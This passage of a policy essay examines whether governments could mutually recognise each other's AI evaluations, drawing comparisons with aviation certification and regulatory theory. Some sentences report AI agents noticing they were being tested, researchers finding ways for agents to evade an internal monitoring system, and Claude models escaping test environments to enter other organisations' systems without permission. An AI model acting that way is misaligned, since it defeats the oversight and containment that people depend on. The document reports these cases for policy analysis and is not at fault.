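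Its most useful rule separates how testers score answers from how they obtain them. Testers should always use the same scoring criteria and graders, because otherwise differences between graders will affect the comparison. Prompts and settings may differ when the aim is to measure each model's best performance, because a prompt that works well for one model may work poorly for another. By this rule, the three reading scores of November 2024 were a fair study of prompting but would have been a poor basis for ranking models.

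The document also guards against testers who adjust a prompt until the score looks good. They should set aside 20–30% of the questions, leave them untouched while they refine the prompt on the others, and report only the score on the questions they set aside. They should also:

- record the model version, the host, all the settings and whether safeguards were on;
- check automated graders against people on a representative sample;
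- report a margin of error and keep full records of the model's answers;
- compare early results with published scores, in case the host is running a degraded version.

Following these rules would probably have exposed Singapore's faulty mathematics score and the lenient Japanese grading. But the document covers only automated capability tests that use existing questions. It excludes tests of safeguards, agents and how a model tends to behave, so it doesn't cover most of the February and July 2025 exercises, although it says many of its practices also suit agents. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), members plan to turn to agents next.

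The members have not decided whether a smaller, cheaper version of a test is good practice, or what testers short of money should do first. They also do not know how to detect a model that recognises a test without saying so. In the July 2025 exercise, agents sometimes said that they were in a simulation. In English alone, this happened at least twice with Model A and five times with Model B.

Another difficulty is how much to publish. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, except about details that could help someone build a weapon or attack a system. A foreign government cannot repeat a test if it is not allowed to see the questions, so the most dangerous capabilities may be the hardest to check. Members of the network could share such questions privately, but a government outside it would have to trust their results.

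### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. They are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable is available to the public and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

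In a hypothetical example, one country tests Mythos and another tests Fable on the same 100 hacking problems. Mythos solves 60. Fable refuses 70 and solves 18 of the other 30. The first country reports 60% and the second 18%. Both have measured correctly, but Fable solved 60% of the problems it attempted, the same rate as Mythos. A real model would probably refuse the more dangerous problems, so the rates would not match this closely.

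A finding about one product can still tell a government something about the other, depending on what the finding is.

| Finding | What it suggests about the other product |
|---|---|
| Mythos solves a hacking problem | The model behind Fable can solve it too, so only the safeguards keep this ability from Fable's users |
| Mythos fails despite serious efforts to bring out its best | Fable will very probably fail as well |
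| Fable solves a hacking problem | Mythos can very probably solve it |
| Fable refuses a hacking problem | Nothing about whether Mythos could solve it |
| Testers cannot get round Fable's safeguards | Nothing about the safeguards on Mythos |
| Either solves a mathematics problem | The other can probably solve it, because the main safeguards concern other subjects |

Recording whether safeguards were on, as the best-practice document requires, would explain the gap between 60% and 18%. But a developer can tighten or loosen safeguards without changing the model, so later readers also need to know which version of the safeguards was in place. Transport Canada handled a similar problem by limiting its G500 and G600 certificate to aircraft it had reviewed.

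### From a measurement to a finding of safety

The members did not intend the exercises to produce safety findings, and the exercises produced none. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes warned in February 2025 against reading the results as showing whether a system was "unsafe or appropriate for release". Vij and colleagues did not reveal which score belonged to Mistral Large and which to Gemma 2, so no government could have acted on the scores.

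To turn a score into a safety finding, a government needs a reason to think the tested ability leads to harm, and a limit on how much harm it will accept. Some evaluators set out that reason in a "risk model", which describes how, for example, skill at solving hacking problems could lead to a successful attack on a hospital. UK AISI lists the use of risk models among the members' open questions, and the best-practice document excludes the interpretation of results.

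Conditions of use also matter. The safety of Fable depends largely on whether its safeguards hold against a very large number of users, some of them malicious. The safety of Mythos depends more on how well Anthropic chooses the organisations that may use it and notices misuse. A government could reasonably use the same 60% figure to support approving Mythos for a hospital's security team and to oppose releasing it to the public.

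Aviation authorities can make a finding from a load test because their rules already state how strong a wing must be. The network has no equivalent rule for how capable of hacking a model may be. If one member reported that Mythos had solved 60 of 100 hacking problems, another could trust the figure and still have no agreed way to decide whether 60 was too many.

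## The case for mutual recognition of AI evaluations, premise by premise

An agreed limit on hacking ability is only one of the things governments would need before they could recognise each other's evaluations. Aviation authorities rely on foreign findings under conditions that took decades to establish, and the case for doing the same with AI depends on how many of those conditions hold. The argument has six premises:

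1. The finding concerns a fixed object, so the product that crosses the border is the one the first government examined.
2. Both governments know which requirement the product met, and they either share that requirement or can list the differences.
3. An accountable certifier made the finding and answers for it.
4. The second government has access to the evidence.
5. Somebody has a duty to report faults that appear later, and to correct them.
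6. Recognition is reciprocal, so each side has a reason to do careful work for the other.

If all six hold, the second government can give the finding legal effect without repeating the whole evaluation.

Industry and governments have both asked for parts of this. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told G7 leaders that the world needs a forum to set "globally accepted standards for testing", according to SecurityWeek. Under *Recital 127*, an explanatory paragraph in the EU's AI Act, the European Commission should pursue mutual recognition agreements with other countries. The recital cites the same World Trade Organization agreement that forbids needless delay in approving foreign aircraft.

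### A fixed object

A type certificate covers one approved design. Each aircraft has to conform to that design, and a company needs approval to change it.

AI developers update their models and safeguards without asking any authority to approve the changes. Government testers also often examine a different version from the one on sale. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American institute in the international network, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers frequently give it models with reduced or removed safeguards so that it can examine national security risks thoroughly.

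Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, argues that a frozen model's capability can still change, because much of it comes from how people run the model. They can let it reason for longer, collect many answers to the same question, connect it to tools and a lasting memory, or compress it to fit on a home computer. In Ansari's example, an ability that takes 10²⁶ arithmetic operations of training in a model that answers in one pass might take 10²⁴, a hundredth as many, in a model that makes repeated attempts. A finding about a model's capability could therefore be too low within months, even if nobody had changed the model.

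Aircraft have a milder form of this problem. A jet that is safe at one weight can be dangerous at another, and airlines fit equipment that the manufacturer never saw. Authorities therefore approve a design together with its operating limits and require approval for modifications. An AI finding could likewise specify the model version, safeguards, tools and maximum effort per task, and stop applying when any of these went outside what was tested.

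This works for a model that runs on the servers of its developer or a few cloud companies, because they can enforce the limits. Ansari rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling models in use and found that fifteen already had commercial technology behind them. None was adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself. Fine-tuning, in which somebody else trains the model further, also removes its built-in controls. For a model that anyone can download, the most useful finding is therefore what it can do without its safeguards. CAISI's tests on models without safeguards provide such findings, although better tools can make them out of date.

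### A shared requirement

Aviation authorities can accept each other's findings without having identical aircraft rules. The FAA and EASA compare their codes rule by rule, and the certificating authority checks the design against the differences. They can do this because each authority can read the other's rules.

European requirements for AI are public but do not set a limit on acceptable risk. The AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them under standardised protocols. Its code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Under the code, each developer defines its own tiers of risk and justifies which ones it considers acceptable, so two signatories could set different limits on hacking ability.

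The American requirements may not be public. *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, complains that the White House has finalised a safety framework but plans to share it, and the criteria for evaluating advanced models, with only a handful of large companies. If that is right, a foreign government cannot tell what passing an American evaluation means or list how its own requirements differ.

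Keeping test questions secret helps because a developer that knows them can train its model to pass. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market of developers, testers and users. When testers kept the details of a test private, scores moved closer to users' satisfaction on most tests but further from it on a few. The researchers present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, so it is weak evidence about real companies. In any case, a government can keep its questions secret and still publish the requirement they test, as examiners publish a syllabus.

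A harder problem is that governments want different things from a safety test. They disagree about which speech is harmful, how much privacy matters and how much risk a useful product justifies, and better protocols will not settle this. But aviation authorities disagree too, and each adds requirements for its own market. Governments could begin with outcomes that almost all of them oppose. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a declaration of 9 November, lists several, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. Its signatories promise a common evaluation framework and findings in a standardised format, but the declaration sets no limits on what a model may be able to do.

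This premise fails today mainly because the requirements are missing or secret. Governments could fix that for a few subjects without agreeing on the rest.

### An accountable certifier

The FAA is responsible for its decision to approve an airliner, even if the manufacturer's own staff made many of the findings. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute test models under voluntary agreements with developers, but they do not approve anything. CAISI made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. A bad result may persuade a developer to improve its model, but the agreements give CAISI no power to stop a release.

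The EU's AI Act allows some foreign organisations to certify AI systems, but this does not extend to general-purpose models. Some high-risk systems, such as certain biometric ones, need a check by an approved organisation, called a notified body, before they go on sale. *Article 39* (European Commission) allows an organisation from another country to do this check if that country has an agreement with the EU and the organisation meets the Act's requirements or an equivalent standard. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) examines how these requirements depend partly on the assessment procedure that the Act assigns to the product. Article 39 is in the chapter on high-risk systems, while general-purpose models have their own chapter and the Commission supervises their developers directly. An American assessor therefore could not use Article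 39 to clear a model such as Claude Fable 5.2 for Europe.

Private auditors may soon do some AI evaluations. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: controls on each model, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives everyone's reports. The accord creates no legal duty, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

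Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX later agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments, so it has an interest in the answer, but the question is a good one because each company hires its own auditor, who reports to that company's board. Evaluators also recognise the conflict. Dave and colleagues note that some have proposed minimum conditions for independent work, covering access to the model, payment that depends on the result, and when an evaluator should step aside.

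Aviation has had the same conflict of interest, since Boeing paid the employees who made findings for the FAA. Delegation can still be safe if a public authority approves the delegates, supervises them closely and takes responsibility for their findings. For AI, accreditation could serve as the approval. The International Accreditation Forum and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation already run arrangements through which countries accept each other's accredited assessors in other industries. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that these networks must extend to AI, with one certificate for how a developer manages its work and another for the product. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national policies, uses membership of such an arrangement as its first criterion for a country's capacity to cooperate across borders.

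Accreditation shows that an auditor can competently carry out an agreed procedure, but it doesn't supply that procedure or make any government responsible for the result. Until CAISI or another public body formally endorses an auditor's conclusion, a foreign government can rely only on the company's claims and the support of an auditor the company paid.

### Access to evidence

An importing aviation authority can ask for test reports, attend tests and audit finished files, but these rights help less when nobody points out which feature matters, as happened with MCAS.

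The assessors with the deepest access to AI developers work for private organisations. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

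Close access produces findings that outside tests could not. Two researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks examining the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to evade it, according to METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026). A foreign government can read such a report, but it has no right to question the researchers or to see what the company removed. The Paris Call does not create that right. In it, developers promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

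Governments have good reasons to limit access to test records and models. A full record of a test on hacking or biological weapons partly explains how to cause harm, and CAISI's agreements allow for testing in classified settings. Each additional government with access to a model also gives thieves another place to steal it from.

However, the second government may only need to know that the first one ran the evaluation properly, which takes less information than repeating it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats checking this as a separate technical goal, and argues that evaluating another country's systems could build trust that everyone is keeping to an agreement. Japan, for example, could send CAISI sealed questions and receive only the scores, or send an observer to watch CAISI repeat a random sample of its tests. The model would never leave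 the developer's control. The developer would have to consent, because its agreement is with CAISI, not Japan.

Allies have already gone beyond this. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, so each government had first-hand evidence. The United States and China are unlikely to do anything comparable soon.

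### A duty to report and correct faults

The state of design must send other countries mandatory safety information for as long as an aircraft type flies, and each importing authority can independently ground the aircraft.

AI companies do disclose some faults. Mascellino reports that Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models got out of a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar incidents. In Europe, developers that sign the code of practice promise to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. The AI Act also lets the Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

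These duties run from a company to its regulator. No government has to tell another that an evaluation it shared has turned out to be wrong. The Paris Call comes closest, with commitments to early warning systems and to mechanisms for shutting down models. But its text on sharing incident information between governments recognises only the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak.

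Governments could add the missing duty in a single clause, although aviation took fifty years to spell out its own version. The clause would not make every fault correctable, because nobody can collect every copy of a downloaded model. Boeing, by contrast, could rewire the 737 MAX fleet because authorities kept it grounded until the work was done.

How much this matters depends on where the model runs. A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can change a safeguard for all users within a day, while airlines have years to fit the MAX's improved sensor system. If the model is downloadable, a warning still helps hospitals and banks prepare, but the developer can do almost nothing to fulfil its duty to correct copies already downloaded. A government that relies on a foreign evaluation of a downloadable model should therefore ask for stronger evidence before release than it would for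 a hosted one.

### Reciprocity

Bilateral aviation agreements give each country's findings the same validity in the other. These agreements are easiest to reach when both countries build aircraft, so the FAA used to discourage requests from countries that had no aviation products to sell to Americans.

The market for AI models is more lopsided. All six companies in the White House Accord are American. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), nine governments back the Paris Call, including Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom, but not the United States or China. Washington may have little reason to accept a Japanese evaluation of an American model that CAISI can test itself. Countries that use models might therefore accept evaluations from the countries that build them without having their own accepted in return.

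One-way recognition is common in aviation, and it works. Fiji accepts the original approval of an aircraft as far as possible, and the United States does not have to accept Fijian designs in return. A country can gain from relying on a foreign finding even if it has no findings to offer. Reciprocity mainly gives the certificating authority a reason to take the other country's concerns seriously.

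Smaller countries may also have more to offer than it seems. In the network's language tests, an automated grader missed more than half of the unacceptable Japanese answers that people caught. Japan's institute could trade findings about Japanese, which CAISI is badly placed to make, for CAISI's findings on hacking. The two would divide the work by subject, whereas aviation authorities divide it by manufacturer.

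Rivals could still exchange findings that a model is dangerous. A government that reports a danger in a model from its own country is acting against its commercial interest, so others have more reason to believe it than if it had called the model safe. The report could be an excuse for keeping the model at home, but a foreign government can often check a claimed ability by looking at what the model did. The United States and China might therefore exchange warnings long before they would accept each other's approvals.

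### Licensing models and certifying jurisdictions

Several proposals would create the missing certifier by law. *Certified Safe* (2024) adapts the FAA's process to any model whose training would use more than a set, very large amount of computation:

1. Before training starts, the developer needs an authorisation that records the model's details, a timetable, the expected growth in its abilities and the security measures that the regulator has verified.
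2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the regulator writes a certification basis for this model, and the developer plans experiments to meet each item.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a deployment card. It sets out the conditions of use and the safety measures the developer must keep up afterwards.

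Aviation has no equivalent of the gate before training. An aircraft manufacturer may design whatever it likes and needs approval only later. AI differs because a model can do harm before anyone sells it, for example if the developer uses it internally or someone steals it.

*Certified Safe* acknowledges five obstacles: unsanctioned use such as internal deployment, writing requirements specific enough to guarantee safety, designing experiments that reliably show a model meets them, the difficulty of identifying risky models by computation, and the burden on American companies. Without such requirements and experiments, governments also can't compare their rules. A licensing law would give an official the power to decide, but the official would still not know how much hacking ability is too much. Ansari's point about repeated attempts adds to the doubts about the computation threshold.

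Other proposals would certify countries instead of models. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would check whether a jurisdiction's oversight meets international standards. Member states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to sell those jurisdictions specialised hardware. The design borrows from ICAO, the International Maritime Organization, and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering.

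The plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) relies more on hardware. National regulators would gradually move from requiring notice of large training runs to deciding, based on independent tests, whether a developer may release a model. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would certify these national systems, and countries without a certified system could not import the most advanced chips. By Belfield's count, regulators would need to watch five to ten companies. The plan assumes that AI progress will keep depending on huge concentrations of chips, and Belfield accepts that it would be much less persuasive if better algorithms or training spread over many sites ended that dependence.

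Certifying a jurisdiction is similar to how ICAO and the FAA audit aviation authorities. It could show that a country has laws, staff and procedures, which would give other governments some of the confidence they need to recognize its evaluations. Governments would also need evaluations of individual models, because certification could not show that the country's testers judged a particular model correctly.

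The sanctions are also stronger against countries that buy chips than against those that make them. When a country fails the FAA's safety assessment, the FAA can limit its airlines because they want to fly to the United States. It is hard to see who could impose a similar penalty on the United States.

### One model, three designs

Suppose CAISI evaluates a new American model that the developer wants to offer in Japan from its own servers. The model solves 60 of 100 hacking problems with its safeguards off, and refuses nearly all harmful requests in English with them on. Suppose also that Japan can legally keep a model off its market. Japan could use the American evaluation in three ways.

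| | Shared evidence | Partial reliance by risk | Full recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Japan receives | The full test record | The record and a signed finding on agreed subjects | An American approval |
| What Japan tests | Whatever it chooses | Listed subjects, such as safeguards in Japanese, and a random sample of the rest | Nothing |
| Who decides on release in Japan | Japan | Japan, which adopts the American finding on agreed subjects | The United States |
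| What happens when the model gains a web browser | Japan reconsiders if it hears of the change | Japan tests the change if new tools are on its list | The United States decides whether its approval still stands |
| What was missing in December 2026 | A common format and developers' consent | Agreed requirements and a duty to announce changes | An American authority that approves models |

#### Shared evidence

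In this design, Japan treats the American record as evidence and makes its own decision, much as Annex 8 lets a country decide what counts as satisfactory evidence about an aircraft. The record must include everything testers should already keep under the network's best-practice document. Japan's testers can then see that the 60 came from a model without safeguards and that nobody tested it in Japanese.

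The design depends most on a fixed object of evaluation and access to evidence, and does not require countries to agree on how much risk is acceptable. The network's members could start now if developers allowed CAISI to pass on its records. The design's weakness is that Japan has to employ people who can interpret the files. A country with no testers of its own would probably have to rely on a summary.

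#### Partial reliance by risk

Here Japan adopts some American findings as its own and checks the rest. The two governments might agree that developers may offer a model's full abilities only to vetted customers if it solves more than 50 of the 100 hacking problems. If CAISI reports that a model solved 60, Japan applies the restriction without repeating the test. Japan's institute spends its time testing the safeguards in Japanese, with human graders, and checking anything else it has listed in advance.

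Mutual recognition could save a lot of work. If ten governments each ran the full evaluation, they would do ten evaluations in total. If one ran it in full and the other nine each repeated a quarter of it, they would do the work of 3.25 evaluations.

As with safety emphasis items, Japan's list would work best as plain facts about the product, such as a new tool, a new language or a higher limit on effort. Japan should also choose the random sample itself. The two governments would need a written requirement for each subject they share, an official at CAISI who signs the finding, prompt notice of changes and faults, and occasional audits of each other's files. They could begin with one subject and add others as the audits found no problems.

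#### Full recognition

Under full recognition, an American approval would let the developer sell in Japan with no further review. This requires nearly all the premises, and the largest gap is the lack of a certifier, because CAISI has no power to approve a model. Congress would have to create a licensing regime along the lines of *Certified Safe*. American officials would also have to check the model against any extra Japanese requirements, including its behaviour in Japanese, and Japan would need to keep the right to suspend it. Any flaw the Americans missed would reach both countries at the same time.

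Aviation gives little reason to hurry into mutual recognition of AI evaluations. The FAA and EASA have relied on each other for decades, share most of their rules and know how conventional aircraft fail, yet they still issue separate type certificates for each other's gliders and hot-air balloons.

#### If the weights are public

All three designs assume that Japan can keep the model out. If the American developer published the weights, people in Japan could download the model whether or not their government recognised the evaluation. An approval would then matter much less than early warning. Japan would need to know before the release that the model could solve 60 of the 100 problems, so that its hospitals, banks and power companies had time to fix the weaknesses it could find.

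## Whether leaders or laggards set the standard others follow

If Japan adopted American findings about AI models, American judgements about risk would influence which models people in Japan use. Accepting another authority's finding always gives that authority some influence. Supporters of recognition tend to expect careful authorities to raise the standards of others, while opponents expect careless ones to lower everyone's. Scholars have looked for both patterns in industries from chemicals to shipping, and there are examples in aviation too.

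Safety depends on the effective standard, the one that products actually meet, which can differ from the law. If every airliner on sale has a feature that only Europe requires, Brazilian airlines will fly with it too, and the European rule is the effective standard in Brazil even if Brazilian law never mentions it. When a government writes a strict rule but does not enforce it, the effective standard is weaker than the law.

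### Three kinds of leader

An authority can lead or lag in how early it acts, how strict it is, and how much others trust its findings. Often no single authority leads in all three. After the second 737 MAX crash, China was the first to ground the aircraft, and the EU later set the strictest conditions for its return. But countries around the world had let the aircraft into service based on the FAA's approval, which few of them had questioned.

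A regulator can be strict in the rules it sets or in how closely it checks compliance. MCAS, the automatic function involved in both 737 MAX crashes, relied on one sensor because Boeing misjudged the danger and the FAA didn't check closely enough, so stricter American rules would not necessarily have helped.

*Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, a paper on the EU's AI Act, attributes the EU's influence abroad to its reputation as a regulator, which leads other governments to copy its laws, and to the size of its market, which leads companies to comply with them.

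### How strict rules spread through trade

*Trading Up* (1995), by the political scientist David Vogel, describes how strict rules can spread without a treaty. California is a large market with strict consumer and environmental rules, and companies that want to sell there have to meet them. If making two versions of a product costs more than making one, they sell the Californian version everywhere.

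*Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) extended this idea to the EU and called it the Brussels effect. Companies may apply a European rule to their business worldwide, which Bradford calls the de facto effect. Having paid for the change, they have a reason to lobby for the same rule at home, so that competitors who don't export have to pay too. If their government adopts the rule, Bradford calls this the de jure effect. Often other countries' laws don't change, even though much of the industry follows the European rule.

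Bradford argues that a jurisdiction can set the world's standard only under five conditions:

1. Its market is too valuable for companies to abandon. European rules on scrapping old cars changed Japanese and Korean cars but hardly affected American manufacturers, who sold almost no cars in Europe.
2. It has the expertise to enforce its rules and the power to shut out companies that break them.
3. It wants strict rules. Until the 1980s the United States set the pace on consumer and environmental protection, and European companies adjusted.
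4. It regulates something that cannot easily move away. European shoppers stay in Europe, but a shipping company can sail under another country's flag.
5. Companies cannot easily treat different markets differently. The barrier may be legal, technical or economic. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001, the deal died everywhere, although American officials had cleared it.

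The fifth condition often fails. Car makers fit different emission controls for different countries, and an employer can pay different minimum wages in each.

One of Bradford's examples is an EU rule that, from 2012, required airlines to hold emission permits for every flight to or from EU airports. Only 9% of the emissions on a flight from San Francisco to London occur in EU airspace, but the airline needed permits for the whole journey. An airline could not sensibly split the flight, so the rule looked certain to spread. But the United States, China and other countries objected, and within a year the EU stopped enforcing it on flights to and from other continents. Bradford expects foreign governments to have little power over European rules, but in this case they had enough to limit one.

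#### When one strict version pays

A company earns a profit of *E* from the strict market before paying *K* to meet the strict rule. It would lose *L* in profit by applying that rule in its other markets, or pay *S* to keep a separate version for the strict market. Compared with leaving the strict market, selling one strict version everywhere gains the company *E* − *K* − *L*, and selling two versions gains it *E* − *K* − *S*. The company therefore applies the strict rule worldwide if *L* is smaller than both *S* and *E* − *K*.

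The table uses invented numbers, with *E* set at 100.

| Product | *K* | *L* | *S* | Gain from one strict version | Gain from two versions | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner with redesigned controls | 20 | 10 | 150 | 70 | −70 | One strict version everywhere |
| AI service on the developer's own servers | 20 | 10 | 2 | 70 | 78 | Two versions |
| The same AI service under a much costlier rule | 120 | 10 | 2 | −30 | −22 | Leave the strict market |

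The airliner and the first AI service face equally costly rules, but the AI rule protects only people in the strict market. If it becomes too expensive, the company leaves that market and the strict authority loses its influence on the product.

### Large markets, private bodies and negotiated recognition

Daniel Drezner gives more weight to market size and to the politics of the largest economies. In a 2007 Cato Unbound essay summarising his book *All Politics Is Global*, he argues that governments with very large markets, at the time the United States and the EU, write the rules that others follow. If they agree, global regulation works. If they disagree and switching rules would cost their own industries too much, each promotes its own rule and the rest of the world splits between them.

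Bradford expects companies that cannot split their production to follow the stricter rule, even while governments disagree. Drezner and Bradford both use genetically modified crops as evidence. Drezner points out that neither Washington nor Brussels changed the other's policy. Bradford notes that some American farmers plant only varieties the EU has approved, because keeping crops separate all the way from field to port is expensive. Some products can therefore converge even if the laws stay different.

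In *The International Politics of Harmonization*, Simmons (2001) studied financial markets, where the United States and Britain dominate. Simmons argues that the spread of a rule depends mainly on whether other countries gain from copying it and whether the dominant centres are worse off if those countries don't. When other countries gain from copying a rule, the market spreads it. Comac's application to EASA fits this pattern, since nobody forces the Chinese manufacturer to meet European requirements but the certificate would attract customers. When other countries don't gain and their failure to copy the rule leaves the dominant country worse off, it has a reason to apply pressure. The FAA does this when it stops airlines from countries with poor safety oversight from adding US flights.

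In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli studied the private bodies that write international product and accounting standards. They found that countries have more influence when their own standard-setters can agree on a position early and present it together. In product standards this has favoured Europe over the United States, where many bodies compete. Aviation reduces this problem by having American and European bodies write standards together, as SAE International and EUROCAE are doing for machine learning.

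Mutual recognition offers a way to trade without a common rule. A product that is legal in one country becomes legal in the other. Nicolaidis and Shaffer (2005), in *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes*, argue that governments accept this only when they can manage it, and that they have four things to adjust:

- how similar the two systems must be beforehand;
- how automatically a foreign approval takes effect;
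- how much of the market it opens;
- which checks and exit rights remain afterwards.

A government that doubts another's rules can insist on a narrower scope or more checks later, and relax these limits as it gains confidence. The US–EU aviation procedures work this way, accepting minor repairs automatically and requiring technical validation for new airliners.

Nicolaidis and Shaffer also explain why aviation is hard to imitate. Under a 1997 agreement covering products such as telecommunications equipment and medical devices, American and European bodies were to test exports against the other side's rules. These bodies had to learn both sets of rules, and manufacturers still had to meet both. American agencies responsible for medicines and workplace safety obstructed parts of the agreement that they thought would compromise their work. By 2004 the European Commission had concluded that such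 agreements could not be achieved without aligned standards. The FAA and EASA also check products against each other's requirements, and they can do so largely because most of their requirements already match.

### The argument that the most lenient authority sets the floor

Opponents of recognition fear that a company will take its product to whichever authority asks the fewest questions. The argument has five premises:

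1. Recognition is automatic, so an approval from any member is valid in all of them.
2. Companies can choose where to apply.
3. Authorities differ in what they demand or in how carefully they check.
4. Companies prefer the lenient authority, because its approval is cheaper and customers do not mind.
5. Authorities gain from attracting applicants, for example through fees, jobs or prestige.

Under the first four premises, the most lenient authority sets the minimum standard for everyone. The fifth gives authorities a reason to keep lowering that minimum, which is the "race to the bottom" that critics of globalisation predicted. Bradford notes that many of the assumptions behind that prediction have not held up. For example, few companies have moved abroad to escape strict environmental rules.

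The argument's second premise does not hold in aviation, because Boeing has to apply to the FAA first and cannot take its aircraft to a friendlier authority. The first premise also fails for new airliners, which go through technical validation. Customers don't treat all approvals alike either, as Malaysia Airlines' caution about the C919 shows.

The fifth premise holds in a different form. A government usually wants its own country's manufacturers to succeed, although its aviation authority doesn't compete for foreign applicants.

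The MAX also shows how recognition can lower the standard even when nobody shops around for a lenient authority. The FAA was probably the most trusted authority in the world, so its mistake reached every country that relied on it. Where each government chooses whom to rely on, a lapse by a respected authority is more dangerous than one by an authority nobody trusts, because nobody adopts the untrusted authority's findings.

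Governments can limit both dangers through the terms of an agreement. *Mutual Recognition in International Finance* (2011) contrasts the European model, which depends on strong common institutions, with a bilateral arrangement between the US Securities and Exchange Commission and Australia. The bilateral model relies on choosing partners carefully, enforcing the terms directly, and setting an end date after which the two sides must renegotiate. Aviation agreements also let either side leave at short notice, but they usually continue until one side ends them.

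### Who led in aviation

The FAA's decades of dominance are a poor test of the theories because the United States had the largest market, experienced engineers and a big aircraft industry, and any of these could explain why other countries followed. Later episodes are more useful because these advantages were split among different authorities.

China's grounding of the 737 MAX is the strongest example of an authority influencing others by acting first. The authorities that followed within two days cited their own evidence, so China's influence on them is hard to measure, though its decision probably made inaction harder to defend. None of them waited for China before clearing the aircraft to fly again. An early warning takes little effort to check and is easy to reverse, so other authorities can act on it without trusting whoever gave it.

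The improved sensor system that EASA obtained from Boeing comes closest to a Brussels effect. Boeing is applying it to the whole fleet, which is the de facto effect, and American law requires it, which is the de jure effect. However, EASA obtained the change by bargaining over one grounded aircraft, not through a general European rule. Canada also obtained a switch for silencing a false stall warning, although its market is much smaller than the EU's. The switch cost Boeing little and helped every pilot, so *L* in the calculation above was small or even negative.

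EASA's ban on certain precision approaches in the MAX did not spread. The FAA never adopted it, and an airline can fly the same aircraft under one operating rule in Europe and another in America. EASA therefore had more influence abroad when it regulated the equipment than when it regulated how pilots use it.

Two strict authorities can also produce a combined standard higher than either of them wrote. Bradford describes this happening to companies that can't make a different product for each market. An airliner built for sale on both sides of the Atlantic has to satisfy the EU's additional requirements on nose-wheel steering as well as the American interpretation of rules on cabin glass. The manufacturer can vary some cabin equipment by customer, but it is unlikely to design two kinds of nose gear.

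China was the first to certify a pilotless air taxi, but no other country appears to have validated its certificate, which shows that being first has limited influence without other authorities' trust. SORA, the drone risk method, was also early, and it spread because authorities could adopt it without giving up much independence.

The C919 is a harder case for Drezner's theory. China has one of the world's largest markets, and a few Asian airlines fly Comac's smaller C909 under approvals granted without waiting for Europe's. This could be the start of a rival standard. But Comac is still seeking EASA's approval for the C919, and if the reports of a hold on Airbus deliveries are true, China is using its market to hurry EASA, not to get other countries to adopt Chinese requirements.

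### What the EU's AI Act has changed so far

The AI Act makes the EU the leading example of a strict AI regulator, but the EU has postponed the Act's most demanding part. In June 2026, the European Parliament adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Raposo, 2026, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*). The law moved the deadline for most high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). High-risk AI built into regulated products has until August 2028 (송, 2026, *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담*).

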